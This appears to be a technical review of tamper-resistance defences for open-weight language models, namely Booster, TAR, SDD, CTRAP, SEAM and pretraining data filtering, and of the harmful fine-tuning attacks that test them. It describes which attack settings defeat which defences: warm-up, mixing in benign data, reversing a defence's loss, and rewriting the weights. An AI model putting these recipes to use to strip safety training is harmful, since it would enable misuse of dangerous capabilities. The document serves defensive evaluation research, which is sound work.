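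Larger models were no harder to attack in experiments that Hossain and colleagues call preliminary and that covered just two such models. With 30 trials and only 64 harmful examples, LoRA brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families.

### Rebuilding and tuning the defences

Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences, mostly with the settings recommended in the original papers, and applied each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They then repeated the full search against all 21 defended models.

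On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the defences Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD left the average score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended models' scores. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 0.4 to between 0.07 and 0.09, but the average score after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70.

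How much this counts against each method depends on what the method was meant to do and how closely the rebuilt version matches the original. RSN-Tune targets accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning, and CRL targets attacks on the model's inputs and internal representations, so neither was claimed to withstand harmful fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues found no benefit from RSN-Tune even with its developers' own code. They raised SDD's learning rate from 0.0000005 to 0.00002 because the published value had little effect, and they reproduced SDD's results only approximately. The evidence against Booster is stronger. Their version gave some protection against a simple LoRA attack on Llama-2-7B, cutting the StrongREJECT score from 0.18 to 0.03, but the searched attacks still defeated it.

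Hossain and colleagues also tuned Booster and a simplified version of TAR, since a defender could object that the attacker got 40 tries and the defence got one. They first found the best weakened attack on each undefended model, allowing at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. With batches of 16, the model trains on a harmful example at most about 20 times. They then searched for the defence settings that best resisted this attack. After that, they ran new searches for both weakened and full-strength attacks on the tuned defence.

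Tuning helped against the weakened attack. It lowered Booster's score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama-3-8B base model. It lowered the simplified TAR's score from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Tuned defences also reduced capability less than the default versions did in five of six cases. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, every version scored at least 0.82.

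Nobody tuned the defences against the full-strength attack, so better settings might exist. The simplified TAR simulated only one attack step during training, while the original simulates 64. Still, the contrast makes it hard to blame Booster's failure on poor tuning alone.

*INSEP* (2026) proposes a defence against abliteration, which removes refusals by suppressing the associated direction in the model's activations. Its threat model gives the attacker unlimited compute to search for settings, but its main comparisons use default settings, and its automated search covers defences rather than attacks, trying 100 configurations of each of five defences. The best of 100 defended models will tend to look better than it is, because some of its advantage comes from luck or from suiting the particular attacks in the test, and only a fresh search by the attacker can correct for that.

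### Worst case, average and the cost of searching

Hossain and colleagues summarise each model with two main scores. The worst-case score is the highest over all nine attacks, and it is closer to $D$ than the second score, which is the average over the malicious attacks. They interpret this average partly as a sign of how much searching an attacker might need.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two models face six malicious attacks. The first model scores 0.85 against all six. The second scores 0.85 against one and 0.30 against the other five, so its average is 0.39. Both have the same worst case, but an attacker trying the attacks in random order needs only one to succeed against the first model and an average of 3.5 against the second. At 40 trials per attack, that is 40 runs for the first model and 140 for the second. This advantage would disappear once somebody published which attack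 worked. In the actual results, the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters lacked even this much protection, because they averaged between 0.82 and 0.85, only slightly below their worst cases.

The average is also a limited measure of effort because each score in it is already the best of up to 40 runs, so an attack that worked in 39 trials counts the same as one that worked once. A more direct measure would be the share of randomly chosen recipes that meet both the harmfulness threshold and the capability limit. If that share is $q$, an attacker choosing at random needs $1/q$ attempts on average. Estimating $q$ would take a separate set of runs, because each Optuna trial depends on earlier results and the trials therefore aren't a random sample.

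The worst-case score can be too high or too low. It may be too high because the best of many noisy results is partly luck. With 313 test requests and a standard deviation of, say, 0.35 between answers, the score has a standard error of about 0.02, so the best of 40 equally good runs would exceed their true value by about 0.04. This excess can't explain scores above 0.74, but it is as large as the gaps between several defences and no defence.

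The score may also be too low, and this error is probably the larger one. The search maximises StrongREJECT alone and applies the capability limit only afterwards, so it can use many of its 40 trials on recipes that ruin the model. Optimising for both harmfulness and capability from the start might find better recipes. The fixed settings also matter. In a separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, raising the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 lifted the best scores from about 0.63 to 0.7, though allowing two other optimisers made no difference. The main search also left out warm-up, which had been decisive against TAR, and the harmful attacks didn't vary the share of benign data, the attacker's most obvious way to protect capability.

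### What passing a search would establish

Booster on Qwen3-8B is an example of a defence that passed against weakened attacks. After tuning, a new search over these attacks reached no higher than 0.07. This is decent evidence that Booster protects this model against short LoRA runs with 2% harmful data, and much better evidence than one failed attack would be. However, the full-strength attack succeeded.

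A defence that survived a search of the full space would be more impressive, but the result would still apply only to the recipes that the search could reach. Forty trials are few for a space in which LoRA's steps, schedule, prompt format and rank alone allow 144 combinations, before the learning rate is varied. If 40 recipes drawn at random all failed, then at the 95% confidence level as many as 7% of recipes could still work. An adaptive search should do better than random choice when some recipes partly succeed, because it can move towards them. If a defence makes every attack fail until the settings are almost exactly right, the search has no partial successes to guide it. Evaluators should therefore add recipes that have beaten similar defences, such as the longer warm-up that defeated TAR, to those the program chooses.

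Evaluators still have strong reasons to run an automated search. It means the defence's developers don't choose the attack settings. They have an interest in weak settings and can pick them unintentionally. An evaluator also needs about the same resources for the search as an attacker would, so a defence that fails within 40 trials would probably have failed soon after release.

However, searching over hyper-parameters will not produce a new kind of attack. Jailbreak-tuning beat ordinary harmful fine-tuning on most of the 21 models because researchers had thought of a different way to write the training examples. Casper and colleagues point out that attackers can also edit, prune or steer a model, and that researchers have mostly tested tamper resistance against fine-tuning alone. Few developers run even fine-tuning tests before a release. OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight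 model for which Casper and colleagues know of published adversarial fine-tuning tests.

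## Making harmful training destroy the model

Self-destruction defences try to make harmful training ruin the model's general ability. The model should stay safe under weak training and become useless under strong training. If this held across the whole range of training strengths, the defender wouldn't need to guess which recipe the attacker will use.

The capability limit in the definition of $D$ allows a defence that makes harmful training destroy the model. But the attacker starts with a safe and capable model and can stop training at any point. Even if the full run would end in a useless model, the attacker wins if harmfulness passes $\phi$ before capability falls below the limit. The defence therefore has to make capability fall below the limit first under every recipe.

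### From higher costs to collapse

Peter Henderson and colleagues introduced the idea in *Self-Destructing Models* (2022). Their method, MLAC, trains against simulated attacks and aims to increase the compute, data and talent needed to adapt a model to a harmful task, while leaving it fit for its original purpose. Despite the paper's title, they didn't aim to make the model collapse. Three later defences do try to tie harmful training to a loss of general ability.

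The simplest of these defences is *SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which pairs about 8,000 harmful prompts with good answers to unrelated questions. A request for help with cyberbullying, for example, might get a short biography of J.K. Rowling. Chen and colleagues removed pairs in which the prompt and answer were too similar in meaning, then fine-tuned the model on the rest in the ordinary way. An attacker who trains this model to give harmful answers also makes its original answers less likely. Chen and colleagues argue that, because those answers are good, the attack should damage the model's general ability to write good answers.

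This argument has a gap, because making the Rowling biography less likely after a question about cyberbullying needn't make it less likely after a question about Rowling. The attacker is also teaching the model to answer the question it was asked, which might repair its ability to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, harmful training reduces general accuracy for some parameter settings, but they don't prove that SDD produces those settings.

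CTRAP chooses the form of the collapse in advance. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, simulate one harmful step of length $s$ along the harmful gradient $g_h$ and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{collapse}}(\theta - s\,g_h)$$

The collapse loss is low when the model predicts a fixed token whatever text came before. The model behaves normally at the released weights, but a step in the harmful direction should push it towards repeating that token. In one example, an attacked model began its answer with "There are no" and then wrote "error" over and over.

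### How SEAM sets the gradients against each other

SEAM works on the gradients directly. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, argue that Henderson's approach remains vulnerable to high learning rates and large harmful datasets because it doesn't connect the harmful objective to the benign one. They create the connection with the last term of this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ul}}(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{up}}(\theta) + \beta\,\frac{\langle g_h, g_b\rangle}{\lVert g_h\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}$$

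- The unlearning loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ul}}$ rewards a high loss on harmful answers. The attacker then needs more steps to bring that loss down, and each extra step should do more damage. A logarithm keeps this term from overwhelming the rest of the training.
- The utility loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{up}}$ trains the model to refuse harmful prompts, using refusals written by GPT-4o. Without it, the model performed close to chance even before an attack.
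- The coupling loss is the cosine of the angle between the harmful gradient $g_h$ and the benign gradient $g_b$, computed on ordinary instruction data. It runs from 1, when the gradients point the same way, to −1, when they are exactly opposed. Minimising it pushes them apart, so that a step that lowers harmful loss raises benign loss.

Wang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0.01, and trained for 500 steps on 4,000 harmful and 4,000 benign examples.

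The coupling loss is hard to minimise because it is already made of gradients, so its own gradient depends on second derivatives. Write $\hat g_h$ and $\hat g_b$ for the two gradients scaled to length 1, and $c$ for their cosine. Then

$$\nabla_\theta c = \frac{H_h\,\delta_h}{\lVert g_h\rVert} + \frac{H_b\,\delta_b}{\lVert g_b\rVert}, \qquad \delta_h = \hat g_b - c\,\hat g_h, \qquad \delta_b = \hat g_h - c\,\hat g_b$$

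The Hessians $H_h$ and $H_b$ are the tables of all second derivatives of the harmful and benign losses. For a model with 7 billion weights, each table has about $4.9 \times 10^{19}$ entries. But the formula needs only the product of each Hessian with one vector, which is the rate at which the gradient changes in that direction. SEAM estimates it by moving the weights a short distance $\epsilon$ and computing the gradient again:

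$$H_h\,\delta_h \approx \frac{g_h(\theta + \epsilon\,\delta_h) - g_h(\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

If a model had a single weight, and the gradient rose from 2.000 to 2.003 when that weight increased by 0.001, the second derivative of the loss would be about 3. The error in the estimate shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon$, until the two gradients are so close that rounding distorts their difference. An $\epsilon$ of 0.001 worked well, while 0.000001 and values of 0.01 or more either damaged the released model or weakened the self-destruction. Including the coupling loss roughly tripled the training time.

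### A conflict in two dimensions

Suppose a model has two weights, a harmful gradient $g_h = (1, 0)$ and a benign gradient $g_b = (-0.6, 0.8)$. Both gradients have length 1, and their cosine is −0.6. An attacker who trains only on harmful data moves the weights by $-\eta\,g_h$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. For a small step, the harmful loss falls by $\eta$ and the benign loss rises by $0.6\eta$, or 0.1 and 0.06 at a learning rate of 0.1.

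Now let the attacker add the benign gradient with weight $w$, so that the step is $-\eta\,(g_h + w\,g_b)$. The two changes become

$$\text{fall in harmful loss} \approx \eta\,(1 - 0.6w), \qquad \text{fall in benign loss} \approx \eta\,(w - 0.6)$$

At $w = 0.2$ the benign loss still rises, by $0.4\eta$. At $w = 1$ both losses fall by $0.4\eta$, so the conflict disappears. Both losses fall for any $w$ between 0.6 and about 1.67.

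For a cosine of $-k$ and gradients of any length, both losses fall when

$$k\,\frac{\lVert g_h\rVert}{\lVert g_b\rVert} < w < \frac{1}{k}\,\frac{\lVert g_h\rVert}{\lVert g_b\rVert}$$

This range closes only at $k = 1$, when the gradients are exactly opposed. With $k = 0.9$ and gradients of length 1, a weight of $w = 1$ still lowers both losses by $0.1\eta$ per step. The conflict makes the attack ten times slower but doesn't block it. Wang and colleagues plotted SEAM's harmful and benign gradients for several parts of the model and found them consistently more than 90 degrees apart in the plane of the plot, but exact opposition would require 180 degrees in the full parameter space.

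Cosine similarity also ignores length. If the benign gradient has length 0.05 instead of 1, a purely harmful step raises the benign loss by only $0.03\eta$, even though the angle is the same. Opposed gradients at the released weights therefore can't guarantee serious damage, which depends on how the gradients' lengths and directions change during the attack.

### What the developers tested

SDD's main tests used 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples, and Chen and colleagues report that it also resisted an attack with 20 times as much data. The main differences between the attacks on SEAM and CTRAP were these:

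| Attack setting | SEAM | CTRAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 to 0.0002, with 0.000001 and 0.000005 in longer runs | 0.00001 |
| Optimiser | AdamW and plain gradient descent | AdamW |
| Weights trained | All, or a LoRA adapter of rank 8 | A LoRA adapter of rank 32 |
| Steps | 250 by default, up to 50,000 | About 200 to 1,000 |
| Harmful examples | 1,000 or 10,000 | 100 to 500 in the purely harmful attacks |
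| Share of harmful data | 100%, or up to 20% | 100%, or 5% to 25% |

CTRAP's narrow test range makes sense for its intended setting, a fine-tuning service where the provider chooses the learning rate, but it provides little evidence about an open-weight release. SEAM's tests cover a far wider range of learning rates and steps, but only one adapter rank and no mixtures between 20% and 100% harmful.

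### The case for self-destruction

In the developers' own tests, an undefended Llama-2 chat model trained on 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples gave answers with the highest harm rating to 50%, 80% and 80% of test prompts respectively. For the SDD model, the figure was 0% each time. Its accuracy on MMLU fell from 47% to 29%, close to chance, after harmful training but rose to 49% after benign training.

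That drop in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the main results don't give the undefended model's accuracy after the same attack. Some of the damage may come from fine-tuning on a small, narrow dataset, since fine-tuning on even random harmless examples reduced general ability in tests by Guan and colleagues.

CTRAP also did well in its developers' tests. After an attack with 500 harmful examples, a classifier flagged 11% of the answers from a Gemma 2 model with CTRAP, compared with 66% without a defence and 58% with the best rival. But CTRAP's rate had been below 3% for attacks with up to 300 examples, so it was already rising by 500. The defence was also sensitive to the length of the simulated step. In a separate test with 100 harmful examples, making the step ten times shorter or longer raised the share of flagged answers from 2% to between 10% and 12%. Zloczower and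 colleagues later weakened both SDD and CTRAP by training for longer. They did not test SEAM, so the figures for SEAM come only from its developers.

Wang and colleagues measure harmfulness with a classifier, on a scale from 0 to 100, and capability by average accuracy on four tests. An undefended Llama-2 chat model scored between 47 and 80 for harmfulness after 250 steps, depending on the learning rate, and kept a capability of about 50. The SEAM model started with about the same capability:

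| Learning rate | Steps | Rate × steps | Harmfulness | Capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.000001 | 2,500 | 0.0025 | 6.3 | 45.5 |
| 0.00002 | 250 | 0.005 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| 0.00005 | 250 | 0.0125 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 0.000005 | 2,500 | 0.0125 | 9.7 | 40.5 |
| 0.000001 | 12,500 | 0.0125 | 9.9 | 39.2 |
| 0.00008 | 250 | 0.02 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| 0.0001 | 250 | 0.025 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| 0.0002 | 250 | 0.05 | 0.0 | 26.6 |
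| 0.000001 | 50,000 | 0.05 | 0.0 | 25.7 |
| 0.000005 | 12,500 | 0.0625 | 0.0 | 25.7 |

The 250-step rows are averages over 20 random seeds, with little variation between them. Few other defences have had tests this thorough.

The third column shows roughly the furthest AdamW can move each weight. Capability depends mostly on this distance, whether the attacker covers it in a few large steps or many small ones. Capability stays near 40 up to a distance of 0.02 and has collapsed by 0.025. This is good evidence for the dilemma, because an attacker can't avoid the collapse by lowering the learning rate and training for longer.

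Harmfulness follows distance less closely than capability does. Three of the runs cover a distance of 0.0125 and end with similar capability, but the two slower ones are about three times as harmful, though they may also have used more distinct examples. At the lowest learning rate, the model had a harmfulness of 9.9 and a capability of 39.2 after 12,500 steps, and had collapsed by step 50,000. An attacker would want to inspect the models between those two points.

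Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if harmfulness exceeds 10 while capability stays above 30. No attack in the table meets this standard, though two come very close. Three of their other results do meet it:

- SEAM trained on seven categories of harm and attacked with the remaining ones reached a harmfulness of 11.7 and a capability of 49.7.
- A Llama-3 model with 3 billion parameters reached 17.5 and 40.4.
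- A Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters reached 12.6 and 35.5.

These breaches are small, whereas undefended models reached 27, 77 and 78 under the same attacks. If the relative loss of capability were limited to 10%, as in *TamperBench*, only the first breach would count, because the two Llama-3 models had lost 21% and 36% of the capability they had at release. A stricter capability limit helps this kind of defence because it disqualifies the attacker's model sooner. SEAM can also leave honest users with a less capable model. It lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's capability from 61.5 to 55.2 before any attack, though the Llama-2 model lost less than one point.

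Honest users could still fine-tune the Llama-2 SEAM model. Its accuracy on four ordinary tasks was similar to the undefended model's, and training on 2,000 sensitive but harmless prompts didn't trigger a collapse. But attacks that edit the weights without any training worked almost as well on the SEAM model as on the undefended one.

### Adding benign data

Wang and colleagues tested benign data in two ways, both at a learning rate of 0.00005. In one, they added a benign loss to the attack with a weight of up to 0.2. Harmfulness rose from 3.1 to 9.4, and capability rose from 42.7 to 44.6. In the other, they used a dataset that was 20% harmful and 80% benign. Harmfulness reached 9.5 and capability was 50.8, practically the same as before the attack. (At the four settings with harmful data, the harmfulness scores were 5.5, 5.5, 9.1 and 9.4 in one test and 5.5, 5.5, 9.1 and 9.5 in the other,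 so one table may contain a copying error.)

SEAM still did much better than no defence, since the undefended model scored 66 and 77 at the same settings. But adding benign data improved both of the attacker's scores compared with purely harmful training. The two-dimensional example predicts the gain in capability but not the gain in harmfulness, which may have occurred because a less damaged model can give more coherent harmful answers.

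The model also didn't self-destruct in the mixed-data test. Its harmfulness stayed low because of continued resistance, as with an anchoring defence, so the result depends on how long that resistance lasts. The same is true of the LoRA attacks, which left capability between 44 and 49 and harmfulness between 5 and 9. A longer attack or a higher rank might cause a collapse or overcome the refusals, and the tests don't show which would happen first.

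The test with the added benign loss probably stopped at too low a weight to settle the matter. In the two-dimensional example, a weight of 0.2 is well below the 0.6 at which the conflict disappears. SEAM's unlearning loss may also lengthen the harmful gradient, which would raise the required weight further. Wang and colleagues leave attacks that preserve capability while training for specific harmful tasks to future research. These attacks are the most likely to break the defence, so "self-destructive" fairly describes the model's response to purely harmful data but is less certain to describe its response to mixed training.

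### Once the weights have moved

The coupling loss controls the angle between the gradients only at the weights where the defender computes it. After the attack has moved the weights by $u$, the gradients are roughly

$$g_h(\theta + u) \approx g_h + H_h\,u, \qquad g_b(\theta + u) \approx g_b + H_b\,u$$

and nothing in SEAM's loss requires these to be opposed as well. Zloczower and colleagues make this point about every defence of this kind: the link between harmful and benign training is a property of the released weights, and nothing enforces it afterwards.

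The loss clearly has some effect beyond that point. With $\beta$ at 0.0001, an attack of 250 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001 left the model with a harmfulness of 67.5 and a capability of 47.3. With $\beta$ ten times higher, the same attack left harmfulness at 0.0 and capability at 25.1. Removing the coupling loss also left capability mostly intact after an attack. Wang and colleagues then tried an attacker who knows the method and adds the coupling loss with its sign reversed, to undo its effect on the gradients. At a learning rate of 0.00005, this raised harmfulness only to 8.2 and lowered capability to 35.5. They suggest that the attacker can't easily reverse the training that set the trap.

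It's less clear that gradient conflict destroys the model. After a strong attack, the SEAM model answered with strings of common words such as "to", "the" and "and". A model in that state can't give high probability to fluent harmful answers, so its harmful loss presumably hadn't fallen either. This looks more like divergence than an exchange of general ability for harmful ability. The coupling loss may have placed the model in a region where harmful training soon becomes unstable. Ordinary overshooting can't be the whole explanation, because the model also collapsed at very low learning rates. Plotting both losses and the angle between the gradients throughout an attack would help distinguish these explanations.

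How much protection to expect depends on what causes the damage. If the cause is conflict, benign data should reduce it. If the cause is an unstable region, the attacker has to avoid that region, and which weights they train may matter more. When Wang and colleagues froze 11 of the model's middle layers during an attack at a learning rate of 0.0001, capability ended at 37.3 instead of 25.8 and harmfulness at 6.4 instead of 0.2. Both changes favoured the attacker, though the attack still failed by their standard.

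### Repairing the damage

Wang and colleagues also tried to restore a collapsed model. They trained it on 10,000 examples, either all benign, all harmful or half of each, for 62,500 steps (50 passes in batches of eight). Its capability score rose from 24.5 to at most 25.8, compared with 51.6 for the original model. They conclude that full restoration might take as many resources as training a model from scratch. That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence, since they used only one optimiser and one learning rate, 0.00005.

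An attacker would rarely need to restore a collapsed model, because they could start again from the released weights and stop training sooner. They would also know from the collapse roughly how far they can train the model.

An attacker has a better chance of repairing a model that has lost only some of its capability. The coupling could help the defender here, because if the gradients are still opposed, benign training that restores capability will also raise the harmful loss. But alternating small harmful and benign steps has nearly the same effect as combining them, so the condition from the two-dimensional example applies again. Unless the gradients are exactly opposed, some balance of harmful and benign training lowers both losses, at least for small steps. The attacker can find that balance by trial and error.

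## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

The defences described so far start with a model that has already learned dangerous material and try to stop an attacker from recovering it. A developer can instead leave the material out of the pretraining data, the large body of text a model first learns from, so that the weights contain nothing for an attacker to recover.

Against some attackers, this gives a guarantee that covers every recipe. Suppose a hazardous fact $F$ is equally likely to be any of four possible answers, and neither the released weights $\theta$ nor the attacker's data $\mathcal{D}$ contain any information about which one is right. The attacked model depends only on $\theta$, $\mathcal{D}$ and the attacker's other settings $r$, so

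$$F \perp (\theta, \mathcal{D}, r) \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr(\text{the attacked model picks } F) = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of". No learning rate, schedule, adapter rank or number of steps can do better than guessing. If a defence has only suppressed the knowledge, the weights still depend on $F$, and training can bring the answer out even when the data is harmless, as it did with RepNoise and TAR.

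The guarantee has two weak points. First, an attacker can put $F$ into the training data, so the protection then depends on how much data and training the attack needs. Second, scientific facts are connected, so a model may be able to work out $F$ from text the developer allowed.

### Filtering in two stages

Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested the approach in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens were a separate training phase with more scientific and instructional text.

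Their filter starts with a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a Llama model extracted from papers related to biological threats. A document containing at least two of these terms goes to a second stage, where a small classifier keeps or removes it. The rest, about 92% of pretraining documents, are kept without further checks. Filtering all the data takes less than 1% as much compute as training, but a developer who already has a model must pretrain a new one to benefit.

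The word list is deliberately broad. In a test that included ordinary web text, it flagged 98% of the documents on hazardous topics, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were about those topics. O'Brien and colleagues used it in two filters. The strong filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase and 9.4% in the last. The weak filter did the same in the main phase, but in the last phase it kept flagged documents that the classifier judged harmless.

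O'Brien and colleagues also found that WMDP-Bio partly measures test-taking skill. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly from the options alone. They therefore reported scores on the other 868 questions separately. They also used a 1,076-question version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the options side by side.

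| Model | WMDP-Bio, all questions | Without the 405 guessable questions | Options not shown | Average of four general tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 34.7% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 33.9% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Both filtered models score close to chance when the options are hidden, and their general ability is about the same as the unfiltered model's. But the unfiltered model had limited dangerous knowledge to begin with. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 72% on the full test, so filtering would have to remove more from a stronger model.

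### An attack with 24,453 papers

In the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues supplied the missing knowledge directly by fine-tuning each model on 24,453 biology papers, including those the makers of WMDP-Bio had used to write questions. Two passes through the papers took about 10,000 steps in batches of 16 and covered 305 million tokens. They made two runs with full fine-tuning and two with LoRA, all at a learning rate of 0.00002. Mixing in ordinary text didn't make the attack stronger.

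They conclude that the filtered models resisted this attack throughout and lasted more than ten times as long as models defended after pretraining. Their main comparison was with circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activations on hazardous text. Before any attack, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions.

The difference between the two methods was clearer when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on harmless text from Wikipedia. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change. We would expect this result if the independence argument is right, and it is the best evidence that the filtered models lack the knowledge rather than containing it in suppressed form.

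The evidence on how well this defence holds against an attacker who has the papers is less complete. All four runs used the same learning rate, and the published curves show only the average across runs.

O'Brien and colleagues also compared their 10,000-step attack with the longest attacks in ten earlier papers on biological knowledge, which ranged from 8 to 3,000 steps. This is a large increase in steps, but the number of examples per step varied. The 3,000-step attack used one example per step. The attacks by Qi and colleagues on TAR ran for only 1,000 steps but used batches of up to 64, for as many as 64,000 examples, counting repeats. The attack on the filtered models used about 160,000, or 2.5 times as many. These figures also measure how long each attack ran, not how long the defence lasted, and some of the earlier attacks ran for much longer than they needed to.

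### The filtered model in the learning-rate sweep

The 2026 sweep by Rosati and colleagues included the model with the strong filter, and its results seem to be different. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the model's score on WMDP-Bio rose from 40.8% to only 47.6% in 510 steps. At 0.00003, it reached 61.8% in about 126 steps. No other earlier defence in the sweep lasted longer than 70 steps on average at either rate, but 126 steps is still far fewer than 10,000.

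The two attacks differ in almost every respect:

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Rosati and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | 24,453 biology papers | 1,020 WMDP-Bio questions |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.00001 and 0.00003 |
| Batch size | 16 | 6 |
| Steps | About 10,000 | Up to 510 |
| Test | 868 questions that are hard to guess, and 1,076 with the options hidden | 255 held-out questions of all kinds |
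| Starting score (strong filter) | 34.7% and 24.4% | 40.8% |
| Point of comparison | The unfiltered model, at 43.2% and 36.3% | A fixed score of 60% |

The starting scores are consistent, since O'Brien and colleagues measured 39.9% for the same model on the full test. The learning rates are also close. At constant rates, 10,000 steps at 0.00002 could move each weight about 50 times as far as 126 steps at 0.00003, so the distance moved can't explain why the shorter attack appears more successful.

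The data and the test probably explain this. In 126 steps with batches of six, the model trains on 756 questions, less than one pass through the training set. If each question has about 100 tokens, that is about 76,000 tokens, compared with 305 million in the other attack. So little text can teach the model which kinds of answers tend to be right on this test, but not a whole missing field of biology.

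As a rough estimate, if the model learned to answer all the guessable questions, which make up 31.8% of the full test, and stayed at 34.7% on the rest, it would score $0.318 + 0.682 \times 0.347 \approx 0.555$. It would have gained more than 15 points without learning any hazardous facts, and it would score higher than the unfiltered model did before any training.

That leaves about six points to explain. With 255 questions, a score near 60% has a standard error of about three points, and stopping a run the first time it passes 60% tends to record a score that is too high by chance. Some training questions probably also cover the same facts as held-out ones, in which case the attack did supply a little of the missing knowledge.

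Two results from *Deep Ignorance* support this explanation. Training a filtered model on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from a different test raised its score on the 868 harder questions by only 2 points, so practice with the format doesn't restore the knowledge. An attack on the model's internal activations was surprisingly effective at raising multiple-choice scores but failed when the options were hidden. O'Brien and colleagues suspect it improved the model's test-taking.

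The results are therefore compatible, but each supports a narrower claim than it seems to. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on papers at one learning rate. The sweep shows that a filtered model can quickly pass a 60% threshold on the full test, which the unfiltered model didn't meet either, but it doesn't show that the model recovered what the filter had removed. Running the question-based attack on both models and scoring only the harder questions would show whether the gap between them remains.

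The low score at a learning rate of 0.00001 is also weak evidence for filtering. Rosati and colleagues report that this is about the lowest rate at which even the unfiltered model trains effectively, so the filtered model may simply have been learning slowly.

### Missing information and slow learning

An attacker who has the right data can in principle teach a model anything, so durability depends on how fast the model learns. The model's ignorance alone doesn't determine that speed. Suppose a model has one weight $w$, which starts at 0, and predicts $w$ when the correct answer is 1. The weight contains no information about the answer. With a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$ and a learning rate of 1, one step of plain gradient descent moves $w$ to 1.

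We can also write the same model as $w = 0.01u$ and train $u$ instead. The gradient with respect to $u$ is $-0.01$, so one step moves $u$ to 0.01 and $w$ to 0.0001. Both versions start with the same prediction and the same lack of knowledge, but this one learns 10,000 times more slowly. The attacker can cancel the effect by rewriting the model in terms of $w$ or raising the learning rate.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) makes this argument more generally. It points out that models with the same mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another, can respond very differently to training. The paper constructs a model that is independent of the harmful data yet recovers the harmful capability in one gradient step. Because an attacker can rewrite the weights without changing the model's outputs, any guarantee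 has to cover the fastest attack on any equivalent version of the model.

The paper also reports an experiment on the models from *Deep Ignorance*. Changing the unfiltered model's weights without changing the function they compute gave it the same apparent tamper resistance as the filtered model, and took little compute. The paper concludes that filtering may add little or no resistance once an evaluation accounts for such changes.

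This is a serious objection to treating a slow attack as proof that knowledge is absent, or as a guarantee that learning will stay slow. But it doesn't undermine the independence argument for attackers who lack the relevant data. Rewriting the unfiltered model also doesn't remove any of its knowledge, so it can still answer questions that the filtered model can't. The dispute is over how much work an attacker must do once they have the missing material.

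*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Filtering made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at tasks involving viral proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed families restored nearly all the lost performance, though larger models needed more compute. This suggests that, for knowledge of this sort, filtering protects only as long as the attacker can't obtain the data or the compute, and many protein sequences are in public databases.

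Developers can also try to make the missing material harder to learn. O'Brien and colleagues mixed in documents with false information about biological threats. The attacked models may have learned a little more slowly on multiple-choice questions, but on other tests the false documents often made things worse. Warming up the learning rate made the attack on these models slightly stronger, much as it did against TAR.

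Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success with gradient ascent, which changes the weights to raise the loss on chosen text. To suppress medical knowledge, they alternated it with ordinary pretraining on filtered data. They then measured how much medical text from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, a model needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on new papers. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much as one trained with filtering alone.

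That is a large difference, and the trade-off with ordinary ability improved as the models grew. But gradient ascent acts partly on how the model learns, and the objection about equivalent versions of a model applies at least as strongly here. An attacker who changed the learning rate or rewrote the weights might need far less than 20 times the data.

### Knowledge in a part the developer can delete

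Filtering also depends on labelling the data correctly. A filter that is too narrow misses dangerous documents, and one that is too broad removes useful knowledge. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed letting the model learn the unwanted material in a chosen part of the network, which the developer can then delete.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. They reserve some of the network's units for the unwanted topic and treat each training example according to its label:

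- If the example is clearly about the topic, they compute all the gradients but update only the reserved units.
- If it is clearly about something else, they switch the reserved units off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- If the label is uncertain, they train the whole network normally.

After training, the reserved units are set to zero. This removes their weights from the released model, so the attacker has nothing there to reactivate.

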